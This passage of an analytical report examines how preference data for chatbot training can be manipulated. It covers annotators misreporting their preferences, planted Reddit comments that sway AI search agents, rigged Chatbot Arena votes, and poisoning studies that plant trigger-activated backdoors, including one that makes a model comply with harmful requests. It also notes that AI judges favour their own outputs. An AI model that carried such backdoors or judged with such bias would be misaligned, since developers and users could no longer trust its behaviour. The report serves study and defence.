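They give a small example, to which one can attach names. Nadia cares only about brevity and Paul only about warmth. The developer can train the chatbot in one of two styles:

| | Brevity | Warmth | Benefit to Nadia | Benefit to Paul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Style B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both answer honestly, the developer chooses A. If Nadia instead judges the pairs as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, style A appears to give her 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its apparent total falls to 0.5. The developer then chooses B, Nadia's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Paul gets nothing. A similar lie also succeeds when the developer maximises the benefit of the worst-off annotator instead of the total.

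Most developers pool everyone's comparisons in one reward model instead of estimating weights for each annotator. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a response does well if it beats many alternatives. Annotators can manipulate that rule too. An annotator who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by reporting that some poor response C is better than B.

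One annotator who lies can wipe out almost all the value the others would have received. Suppose ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights up to 10. Style A scores 0.9 for accuracy, so it is worth 9 to them in total. Style B scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for emojis, which nobody wants, but it has a trace of the rhyme that an eleventh annotator enjoys. She answers as if she gave emojis the maximum weight of 10. B then appears to be worth 10 and wins, which gives her a little rhyme and the other ten nothing they wanted.

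This is a simplified version of the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, and it depends on one annotator being able to express as strong a preference as all the others combined. When a developer pools comparisons from thousands of people, each person has much less influence. The proof shows only what can happen in the worst case.

### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with k annotators may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, however much data it has. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. When at least three outcomes are possible, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must always let the same voter decide. Suppose there are ten annotators, and the deciding one's favourite option is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while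 another option is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule picks her favourite and loses nearly nine-tenths of the possible benefit.

Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up a little strategyproofness in return for better results:

1. It estimates each annotator's weights separately from her comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across annotators.
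3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

As in the bluntness example, an annotator can't pull the median towards her by exaggerating. She may still gain a little by lying, because estimation errors can make a negative weight look positive, and a lie might exploit that. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

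The guarantee on the chatbot's quality requires more comparisons. One part of the possible shortfall shrinks as annotators join, but another is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each makes. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that second part constant, which means eight times as many in total. These terms give an upper limit on the shortfall, so the method may do better in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues provide only proofs and did not test it with real annotators.

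Ordinary annotation breaks several of the assumptions. The method needs a list of the features people care about and a developer who can adjust each one independently, but a chatbot's answer can't be both very short and very thorough. The method escapes the 1/k limit through independent adjustment, so the guarantee doesn't hold when features conflict. Each annotator must also judge enough varied pairs to cover everything the model might do. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which is not many if tastes differ on dozens of features. For forum votes, the developer usually can't tell which votes came from the same person.

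The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose six annotators slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and four love them, with a weight of +1. The average weight is +0.34, so jokes would benefit the group overall, but the median is −0.1, so the chatbot learns to avoid them. Recruiting more people with the same mix of tastes wouldn't change that. The result that the method approaches the best possible behaviour therefore can't hold when tastes are this lopsided.

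### Charging people for influence

A developer could charge for influence instead of limiting it. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that trains one model for several clients with different preferences. They show that clients usually gain by misreporting their preferences if the provider simply maximises the total reported benefit. To address this, they extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, in which each client pays for the loss its report causes the others.

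If Nadia and Paul were clients, Nadia's lie would leave Paul worse off by 0.5, so she would pay 0.5 for a style worth 0.75 to her and gain 0.25. If she were honest, she would gain 0.5 and pay nothing, because Paul would have chosen style A anyway. Paul would pay 0.25 even if he reported honestly, because without him Nadia would have had style B. Sun and colleagues find that honesty remains close to optimal when the provider measures preferences with some error.

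The scheme suits companies that share a customised model better than it suits annotators, who come to earn money. It also gives more influence to whoever can pay more, which is a poor way to decide how a chatbot should discuss religion. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) uses payments in a different setting, where several parties' models jointly write a text, and simply assumes that people who label data for RLHF are honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. (Peer prediction, which rewards honest effort, doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes annotators care only about their pay.)

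### Covert promotion on Reddit

The clearest evidence of people trying to influence chatbots comes from marketing. In mid-2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were posting covertly so that AI search engines would repeat their claims, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. A moderator later described a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, posted screenshots from an app, and added a link to the app after people had replied. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

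Agencies openly sell this kind of exposure. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions. At the starting price, that is $25 to $71 per mention.

A short piece of text may be enough to change an AI agent's answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a study in which Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University tested agents that search the web and write answers with citations. They simulated the manipulation by altering Reddit comments before the agents read them, rather than posting on Reddit. A snippet of about 13 words often changed the answer. In one test, they added a sentence recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca to a comment about food in Austin, and the agent then recommended the restaurant for Mexican food and cited the thread.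 They also got an agent to recommend a dating app that doesn't exist. Snippets worked especially well when their wording resembled the user's question.

All of this concerns retrieved answers. The model doesn't learn anything from the comment, and the recommendation should disappear once a moderator deletes the comment and the agent searches again. The effect also depends on how often a chatbot consults Reddit, which can change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August, according to the tracking company Promptwatch. Promptwatch doesn't know why and hasn't ruled out a fault in its data.

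Promotion could still reach training data, because developers with a licence receive the same comments and their scores. If a marketer buys upvotes for a planted comment, a dataset built like SHP would record it as the preferred answer. There is no public evidence that this has changed a reward model. Marketers seem to want to appear in today's search answers, and a vote that might influence a model next year is worth less to them.

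### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank is good publicity. DeFi Rate reports that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which models will lead, which gives them a more direct interest in the rankings.

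*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, simulates an attack on the ranking. The attacker must first work out which model wrote a response. A simple program could do this from the words in it with about 95% accuracy if the attacker chose suitable prompts. He then votes for his model whenever it appears. Using 1.7 million past votes, the researchers estimated that lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place would take 3,127 false votes. But the attacker would have to enter about 206,000 prompts, because his model appears in only a small share of the contests.

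*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting in contests where it doesn't appear. Chatbot Arena's scoring formula links all the models' scores, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. For example, the attacker can vote against the model one place above the target, whoever its opponent is. In simulations, rigging every contest this way raised a model's rank with only hundreds of votes, whereas voting only when the target appeared could take more than 10,000 contests to gain a single place.

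A small number of votes can change which model ranks first because the leading models are so close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings would change the top model on most such platforms. The study tested how fragile the rankings were using existing votes and did not look for fraud.

Defences can make an attack far more expensive. The Google and university researchers estimated that it would cost about $440 on an unprotected site, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises models. If the site counted only votes on new prompts, each prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. Logins and limits per account would force him to acquire many accounts. The site could also publish a slightly altered ranking to expose attackers who copy it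 to make their other votes look normal, but honest readers would then see a less accurate ranking.

Arena already had bot detection and other protections, and at the time of the study it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. Both sets of attacks were simulations, which show what could happen to rankings but don't measure any effect on training.

### When developers train for the ranking

Developers can also gain an advantage without dishonest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of several is probably too high. If the margin of error is 20 points either way, publishing the better of two scores for the same model adds about 6 points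 on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that those two scores lie within the margin of error, that any developer may test several versions, and that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues have an interest too, since many of them work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the advantage. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions privately, but labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.

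Under the same policy, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. They also trained a model with different amounts of Arena data. When this data made up 70% of the training mix instead of none, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

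LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model would rise in the real ranking. But it does suggest that a developer can learn what one group of voters asks and likes without making its model more knowledgeable. If the developer trains on the votes as well as the prompts, rigged votes could also affect how its model behaves, though neither simulation tested this.

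### Payment and the temptation to manipulate

A licensing deal can make a forum a more valuable target. A marketer who plants one comment may reach the training data and search tools of every developer with a licence. The platform may also be reluctant to act against companies that buy its advertising. Reddit's advertising revenue rose 64% in a year to $762 million in the second quarter of 2026, and EMARKETER attributes part of Reddit's growth to marketers' interest in the site. Reddit says it has long experience of removing manipulated content and will ask accounts that seem automated to prove that a human runs them.

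Wikipedia's editors also complain of a flood of promotion, even though its text is free to download. Marketers target a site because chatbots rely on it, whether or not anyone pays for its text. A developer that pays can use its contract to demand identity checks, a record of deleted posts and the removal of votes from fake accounts, which a developer that scrapes the site can't do. Since most contracts are private, outsiders don't know whether buyers make these demands.

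Moderation has limits even when a buyer insists on it. Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, points out that a moderator can't forbid people to recommend restaurants, and a planted recommendation looks much like a real one. Reddit would have to rely mostly on volunteers to spot it. Identity checks would work better against bought votes, because one person with 50 accounts is easier to define and ban than an insincere opinion.

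Paying annotators probably reduces strategic misreporting, because it attracts people who want the money and may not care how the model turns out. Unpaid voters are more likely to take part because they do care. Each paid annotator also has little influence. Someone who made 67 of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, for example, supplied 0.03% of the data. However, payment also attracts more people who are tempted to guess.

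Specialists are an exception because the rubrics they write magnify their influence. A pharmacist who also consults for a drug company could write a criterion that awards points for mentioning the company's product, and it might look reasonable to anyone without her training. Medical journals ask authors to declare such ties, and a developer can ask paid specialists to do the same before they start work.

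## Poisoned preference data and how markets change the risk

A poisoner plants corrupted training examples to teach a model a specific behaviour, such as praising a company, repeating a false claim or dropping its safeguards in certain situations. Many attacks create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will probably see normal behaviour in every test.

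An attacker's options depend on his place in the supply chain:

| Who inserts the data | Text they can alter | Labels they can alter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum contributor | Their own posts | Their own votes | Other people vote too |
| Annotator | Example answers and rubrics, if they write any | Choices in their own queue | They supply a small share of the data |
| Data vendor, or an intruder in its systems | Any | Any | The buyer may check the data |
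| Product user | Prompts, but the model writes the responses | Their own ratings | The model must produce the bad response first |

The move from comparisons to specialist writing gives annotators more scope to poison the data, because they can plant text in the example answers they write rather than only pick the wrong response.

### The first experiments

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) added machine-written preference pairs to two public datasets. The pairs favoured responses that praised or criticised a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The 3,500 pairs planted in the Stanford set of Reddit comments made up 1% of the data, and the 2,000 planted in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's published comparisons made up 4.6%.

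In 65% of cases, a reward model trained on the clean Reddit data already scored the planted kind of response above the comment that voters had favoured, perhaps because a language model had written the response fluently. Poisoning raised that figure to 90%, and with Anthropic's data it raised the figure from 22% to 88%. In most of the experiments, a single round of training with the poisoned reward models doubled how often the chatbots made the statements the attacker wanted.

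The researchers put their pairs straight into the dataset, which a Reddit user can't do. An attacker on Reddit would have to write comments and get them enough votes to outscore other comments. If each planted comment outscored four others in its thread, 3,500 pairs would take 875 comments. At the $25 to $71 per mention that one marketing agency charges, those comments would cost roughly $22,000 to $62,000, plus the price of any votes. They would also have to be in the 18 subreddits that the Stanford team used. A developer that licenses all of Reddit would mix them with far more text.

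In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how much the effect depends on the model. They altered 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that a trigger would make a chatbot mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and trained 22 models on the result with DPO. Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models' mention rates stayed within 2 points of a clean model's. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

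In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, to make models less truthful or less helpful when the trigger appeared. They report a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect, so no single percentage separates safe datasets from unsafe ones.

The models in both studies are now obsolete. The results show that a small share of poisoned data can be enough, but models differ too much for anyone to predict how a current commercial model would respond to the same share.

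### Ratings from ordinary users

Product users have the least control over training data, but developers train on their ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who could only chat with a model and give its responses a thumbs-up could teach it something false. They got the model to produce a false statement part of the time and gave it a thumbs-up when it did. These ratings made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary preference data.

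One of the false statements described an animal that doesn't exist. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model chose this description over the correct answer 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51–65% of the time, depending on the prompt's wording. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

However, at the 10% share, the ratings changed only which of two claims the model picked. The model did not repeat the false claim when the researchers asked an open question about the animal. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were bad, the claim appeared in only 16% of open answers. The ratings taught the model bad habits more easily than false facts. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the model's solutions contained a security flaw that the ratings had rewarded.

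The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, the false choice appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but it is much weaker.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, which is their most important finding for the data market. In a test with false financial headlines, training on 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. They suggest that the bad ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects don't counteract them.

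### Bad data at more than one stage

Developers typically train on example answers first and on comparisons afterwards, and may buy the two from different suppliers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when both contain bad data. The aim was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with DPO in the second stage, they found:

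| Bad example answers | Bad comparisons | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as using equal amounts of poisoned data, but the percentages refer to different totals. The example answers were 4,500 refusals, so 0.5% is about 23 of them. If the comparisons were Anthropic's full published set of roughly 42,000 on harmlessness, the attack on both stages used about 440 poisoned items and the attack on comparisons alone used about 630. Splitting the attack was therefore even more efficient than the table suggests.

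Training on clean comparisons hid the backdoor planted in the first stage but didn't remove it, and a small amount of poisoned data in the second stage brought it back. The attack was harder with a separate reward model than with DPO. Corrupting 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned example answers, it worked on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters but not on the smallest model.

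A developer that tests each supplier's delivery separately could therefore approve two batches that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading models.

### How much bad data does an attacker need?

Theoretical work seems to suggest that poisoning takes far more data than these experiments used. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many planted comparisons would make a model copy an attacker's target behaviour on every prompt, a number that grows roughly in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe that number as the amount an attacker needs.

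But Nika and colleagues proved that this amount is enough, and a smaller amount might also work. They derive a minimum for DPO, but it is a fixed number minus the size of the clean dataset. If the fixed number is 5,000 and the dataset has 86,000 pairs, the minimum is below zero, so it doesn't rule out any amount.

The experiments also had a much narrower goal. Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 clean comparisons, and on every subject 70% of them favour the behaviour the developer wants. An attacker who wants to cancel that majority on every subject must add 40,000 comparisons, so that each side has 70,000. If he cares about only one brand, and 1,000 of the clean comparisons are about it, he needs 400, or 0.4% of the clean total. If the clean data doesn't cover his subject, as with an invented animal, far fewer may be enough. The number he needs depends on how much clean data contradicts him,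 so adding clean comparisons about unrelated subjects, such as cooking, wouldn't protect the brand.

Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can't add comparisons and can only reverse the labels on existing ones, which is closer to an annotator's position. They use a simplified form of DPO in which each reversed label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount. The number of reversed labels must be at least

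‖g‖ / 2β

where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the clean data pushes the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a DPO setting that limits the effect of each label. If ‖g‖ is 500 and β is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 2,500 labels. He may need more, or find the attack impossible, because the existing pairs may not contain what he wants to teach.

This attacker also sees the whole dataset and chooses the most useful labels to reverse. A vendor's employee with access to the finished file matches the theory better than an annotator, who sees only her own queue.

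Theoretical and experimental results differ on whether DPO or RLHF is safer. Nika and colleagues find that DPO should keep a model closer to its starting point than RLHF does if the attacker's target is far from that point. Sanderson and colleagues found DPO easier to attack in their experiments. These findings can both be true, because the theory concerns simplified models and a complete change of behaviour, while Sanderson and colleagues planted a single backdoor in real language models.

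### From percentages to people

In a pool of 50 equally busy annotators, each one supplies 2% of the labels. One person could therefore reach the 1% that Baumgärtner and colleagues planted in the Reddit data, and three could reach 5%. Larger pools require larger conspiracies:

| Pool, with work shared equally | Share per annotator | Annotators needed for 1% | For 3% | For 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
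| 50 people | 2% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 115 people, as in Anthropic's early comparisons | 0.87% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3,603 people, as in Community Alignment | 0.03% | 37 | 109 | 181 |

These figures assume that the attackers corrupt all their work, which would make them easier to notice. If the annotator in the pool of 50 corrupts only a tenth of her work, she poisons 0.2% of the data. The comparison with Baumgärtner and colleagues also overstates what an attacker could do, because they wrote new responses, while most annotators only choose between existing ones. But annotators in real pools rarely do equal amounts of work, and the trade in accounts allows one person to appear as several, so a single attacker could supply more of the data than these figures assume.

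If the number of bad examples matters more than their share, a large pool offers less protection than the table suggests. Two people who each made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, could supply the 100 bad ratings that had an effect in the financial headlines test.

A vendor can corrupt a far larger share of the preference data than any single annotator can. If a developer buys its comparisons in equal parts from four vendors, each supplies 25%. The leading vendors also share customers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that companies building foundation models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Those customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so an intruder at one vendor could reach several competing models. Concentration also has a benefit, because a large vendor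 can better afford a security team and is more likely to notice the same suspicious annotator on two projects.

### Who made this judgement?

Fu and colleagues point out that a model's owner usually doesn't know the full history of its preference data. The way vendors organise the work helps explain this. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a worker called Katya (a pseudonym) says she first found Mercor through a job advert from another company, Crossing Hurdles. She later joined a project in which several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and other workers reviewed each finished task. The managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for.

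Several people may have changed such a rubric by the time it reaches the developer. If it contains a suspicious criterion, the developer needs the vendor's records to find out who added it and what else that person wrote. But secrecy also makes it harder for a worker to target a particular company, because she doesn't know whose model she is training. Mercor also required Katya to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

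### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026, outsiders got into Mercor's systems without having to pose as annotators, after attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A spokesperson told The Record that the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and was investigating with outside experts. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data.

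Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The stolen material may have included details of how the developers train their models.

Mercor confirmed that data may have been exposed. Its public statement left open whether the attackers could have changed training data, and there is no public evidence that they did. Exposure could still make later poisoning easier. In the theoretical attacks, the attacker knows what the clean data contains, which an outsider normally doesn't. A stolen copy would give an outsider that knowledge and might also reveal which checks poisoned data would have to pass.

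The breach seems to have done little lasting damage to Mercor's business. The company lost Meta as a customer, and Meta had not returned by July. But Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports talks at twice its previous valuation. If customers keep buying after a breach, a vendor has less reason to spend heavily on preventing the next one. Developers could change that by making vendors pay for retraining a poisoned model.

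None of these studies or news reports identifies a production model that anyone has poisoned through bought preference data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a well-made backdoor stays hidden and developers rarely disclose where their preference data comes from. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025 shows that user ratings can make a production model behave worse, though no attacker was involved.

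### Defences

Testing data after delivery is a sensible remedy for careless work, but poisoned data can pass the usual tests. The poisoned reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues predicted ordinary preferences as accurately as clean ones. The planted responses also resembled the originals so closely that attempts to detect them automatically failed. Training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data did weaken the attack. A developer could arrange this by buying example answers and comparisons from different vendors, though the results of Sanderson and colleagues suggest that this won't help if attackers reach both. (Training on tasks that a rule can check avoids preference labels altogether.)

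Other measures limit what one person can do. None of the experiments above tested them, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

Provenance records list who made each judgement, when, and through which company. A developer that finds one planted example can use them to remove everything else from the same account and retrain. The records don't keep bad data out, and they are less useful if the account belongs to someone other than the person using it. For forum votes, the platform may hold such records, but the developer usually doesn't.

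A vendor that caps each annotator's contribution at 0.5% of the dataset needs at least 200 annotators, which may be too many for a rare language or a narrow medical specialism. If the harm depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the data, a fixed maximum per person would be safer, since 0.5% of a million comparisons is 5,000.

With overlapping labels, several people judge the same pair and the majority decides. If three people judge each pair, a lone attacker can change the result only when the other two disagree. As in the inspection example, two honest annotators disagree on 18% of pairs when opinion splits 90–10, but on 48% when it splits 60–40. Overlap therefore protects least on subjective questions, where developers most need human judgement. It also triples the cost of labelling, and doesn't help if honest annotators like the planted text.

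Because some labels will be bad, robust training is designed to reduce the damage they do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) describes one such method. It calculates how much reversing each pair's label could change the model, then removes the pairs with the largest potential effect, without trying to identify which labels are false. One version adds a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

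The first test of the method used 160,000 Reddit pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, and measured how far the trained model's choices drifted from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the drift from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker had instead chosen labels that pushed the model towards a particular target, removal alone raised the drift from 0.289 to 0.335. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, and combining the penalty with removal reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118.

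Smaller attacks of the targeted kind gave a less encouraging result. The table shows the drift without a defence and with removal plus the penalty, using 6,000 training pairs from each dataset:

| Dataset | 5% reversed, no defence | 5% reversed, defended | 20% reversed, no defence | 20% reversed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Reddit) | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| Anthropic | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
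| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

When 5% of labels were bad, the defence moved the model further from the clean one than the attack did. By this measure, the defence does more good than harm once an attacker controls about a fifth of the labels, which would take ten people in a pool of 50 equally busy annotators. But the measure is an average over many responses, so a backdoor that affects one prompt in 10,000 would barely change it. The tests also used very simple models built on fixed text features, not full chatbots.

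## Whether machine feedback and user feedback can replace bought human data

A developer could avoid careless or unrepresentative annotators and licensing disputes by not buying human judgements. An AI model can compare two responses for less than a cent, a program can check whether code works, and the developer of a popular chatbot can collect millions of conversations without paying for them. If these substitutes were good enough, Reddit's prices and Mercor's choice of recruits would hardly matter for alignment.

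### From principles to verdicts

Anthropic made AI feedback well known in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of responses, following one principle from the list each time, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training a reward model. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

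When a model replaces human judges in RLHF, nothing else has to change, because the reward model learns from the same kind of record whether a person or a model chose the preferred response.

### What a machine label costs

Few studies compare the price of human and machine labels on the same material. One is *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), in which several groups labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, the groups recorded what each opinion was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being reviewed. The researchers then trained models on each group's labels and tested them against labels that two experts had agreed on. The scores below are for one model, Llama 3.1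 8B, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented labels.

| Who labelled | Cost per sentence | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowdworkers | £0.41 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Three students | Course credit | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, run five times | At most about $0.0025 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert, correcting existing labels | Several hours' work in total | 86.4 | 71.5 |

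The machine labels were about as useful as the crowd's and cost less than a hundredth as much. Most of that saving disappears with a more powerful model. The team estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 a sentence, not far below the price of paying three people to label it. The model charges $168 per million tokens it writes, so if it reasons for 5,000 tokens before giving a verdict, the reasoning alone costs $0.84.

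These figures come from sentiment analysis, where nearly every reader agrees that "delicious" is positive. Preference pairs are often longer and usually have no true label. The cheap model also had 30 labelled examples in its prompt, so it still depended on earlier annotation.

Consistency can make machine labels look better than they are. On the simpler task, Gemma's five runs agreed with one another 97% of the time and the students agreed only 63% of the time, yet the students' labels trained a slightly better model. In preference data, too much consistency also makes the reward model overstate how widely people prefer one response to another. If people split 60–40 between two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.41. If a judge picks the more popular response 97% of the time, the gap is 3.48.

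### A few human labels, many machine labels

The most informative test of how much human labels still add is by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of them. The team then sorted good pairs from bad in stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, using written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decision themselves.
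2. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair it got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar unchecked pairs. If it was right but unsure, the system fetched fewer (three if it gave the correct response a 70% chance).
3. Several AI judges labelled the fetched pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.
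4. After eight rounds, people dropped out. Reward models and AI judges sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs, with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels as one of the filters.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs that remained, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The team filtered a random sample of public pairs in different ways to find out which step mattered. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

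A further experiment, however, found that most of the benefit of human data depended on giving annotators good instructions and tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in ordinary crowdwork, improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 when they had those notes plus search engines and AI assistants, the models they might otherwise compete with.

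The team also measured how often each method agreed with its human-checked labels:

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is biased towards the combined methods, because people had used AI tools to make the reference labels. The gap between AI judges and unaided people is more informative. It was 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones.

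The experiment provides little evidence about whose preferences the labels represent. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, some of whom co-wrote the paper. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide and followed set guidelines, which Liu and colleagues admit may miss minority preferences. More than 95% of the pairs were in English. The AI judges are also dated now, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on the whole collection. Better judges might narrow the gap.

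Each human-checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs. For planning, the team assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering. At those prices, $50,000 could buy 60,000 human-checked pairs, 200,000 pairs labeled by AI with human examples and a million automatically filtered pairs. The human-checked pairs would make up less than 5% of the total but 60% of the spending.

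A developer that works this way needs far fewer human labels, but each one influences many machine labels. A bias shared by 20 annotators could therefore spread through 26 million pairs.

### Judges that favour their relatives

AI judges have biases of their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, even after the researchers had accounted for quality. It also points out that a model may show this bias because it rates a certain style highly and writes in that style too, rather than because it favours itself.

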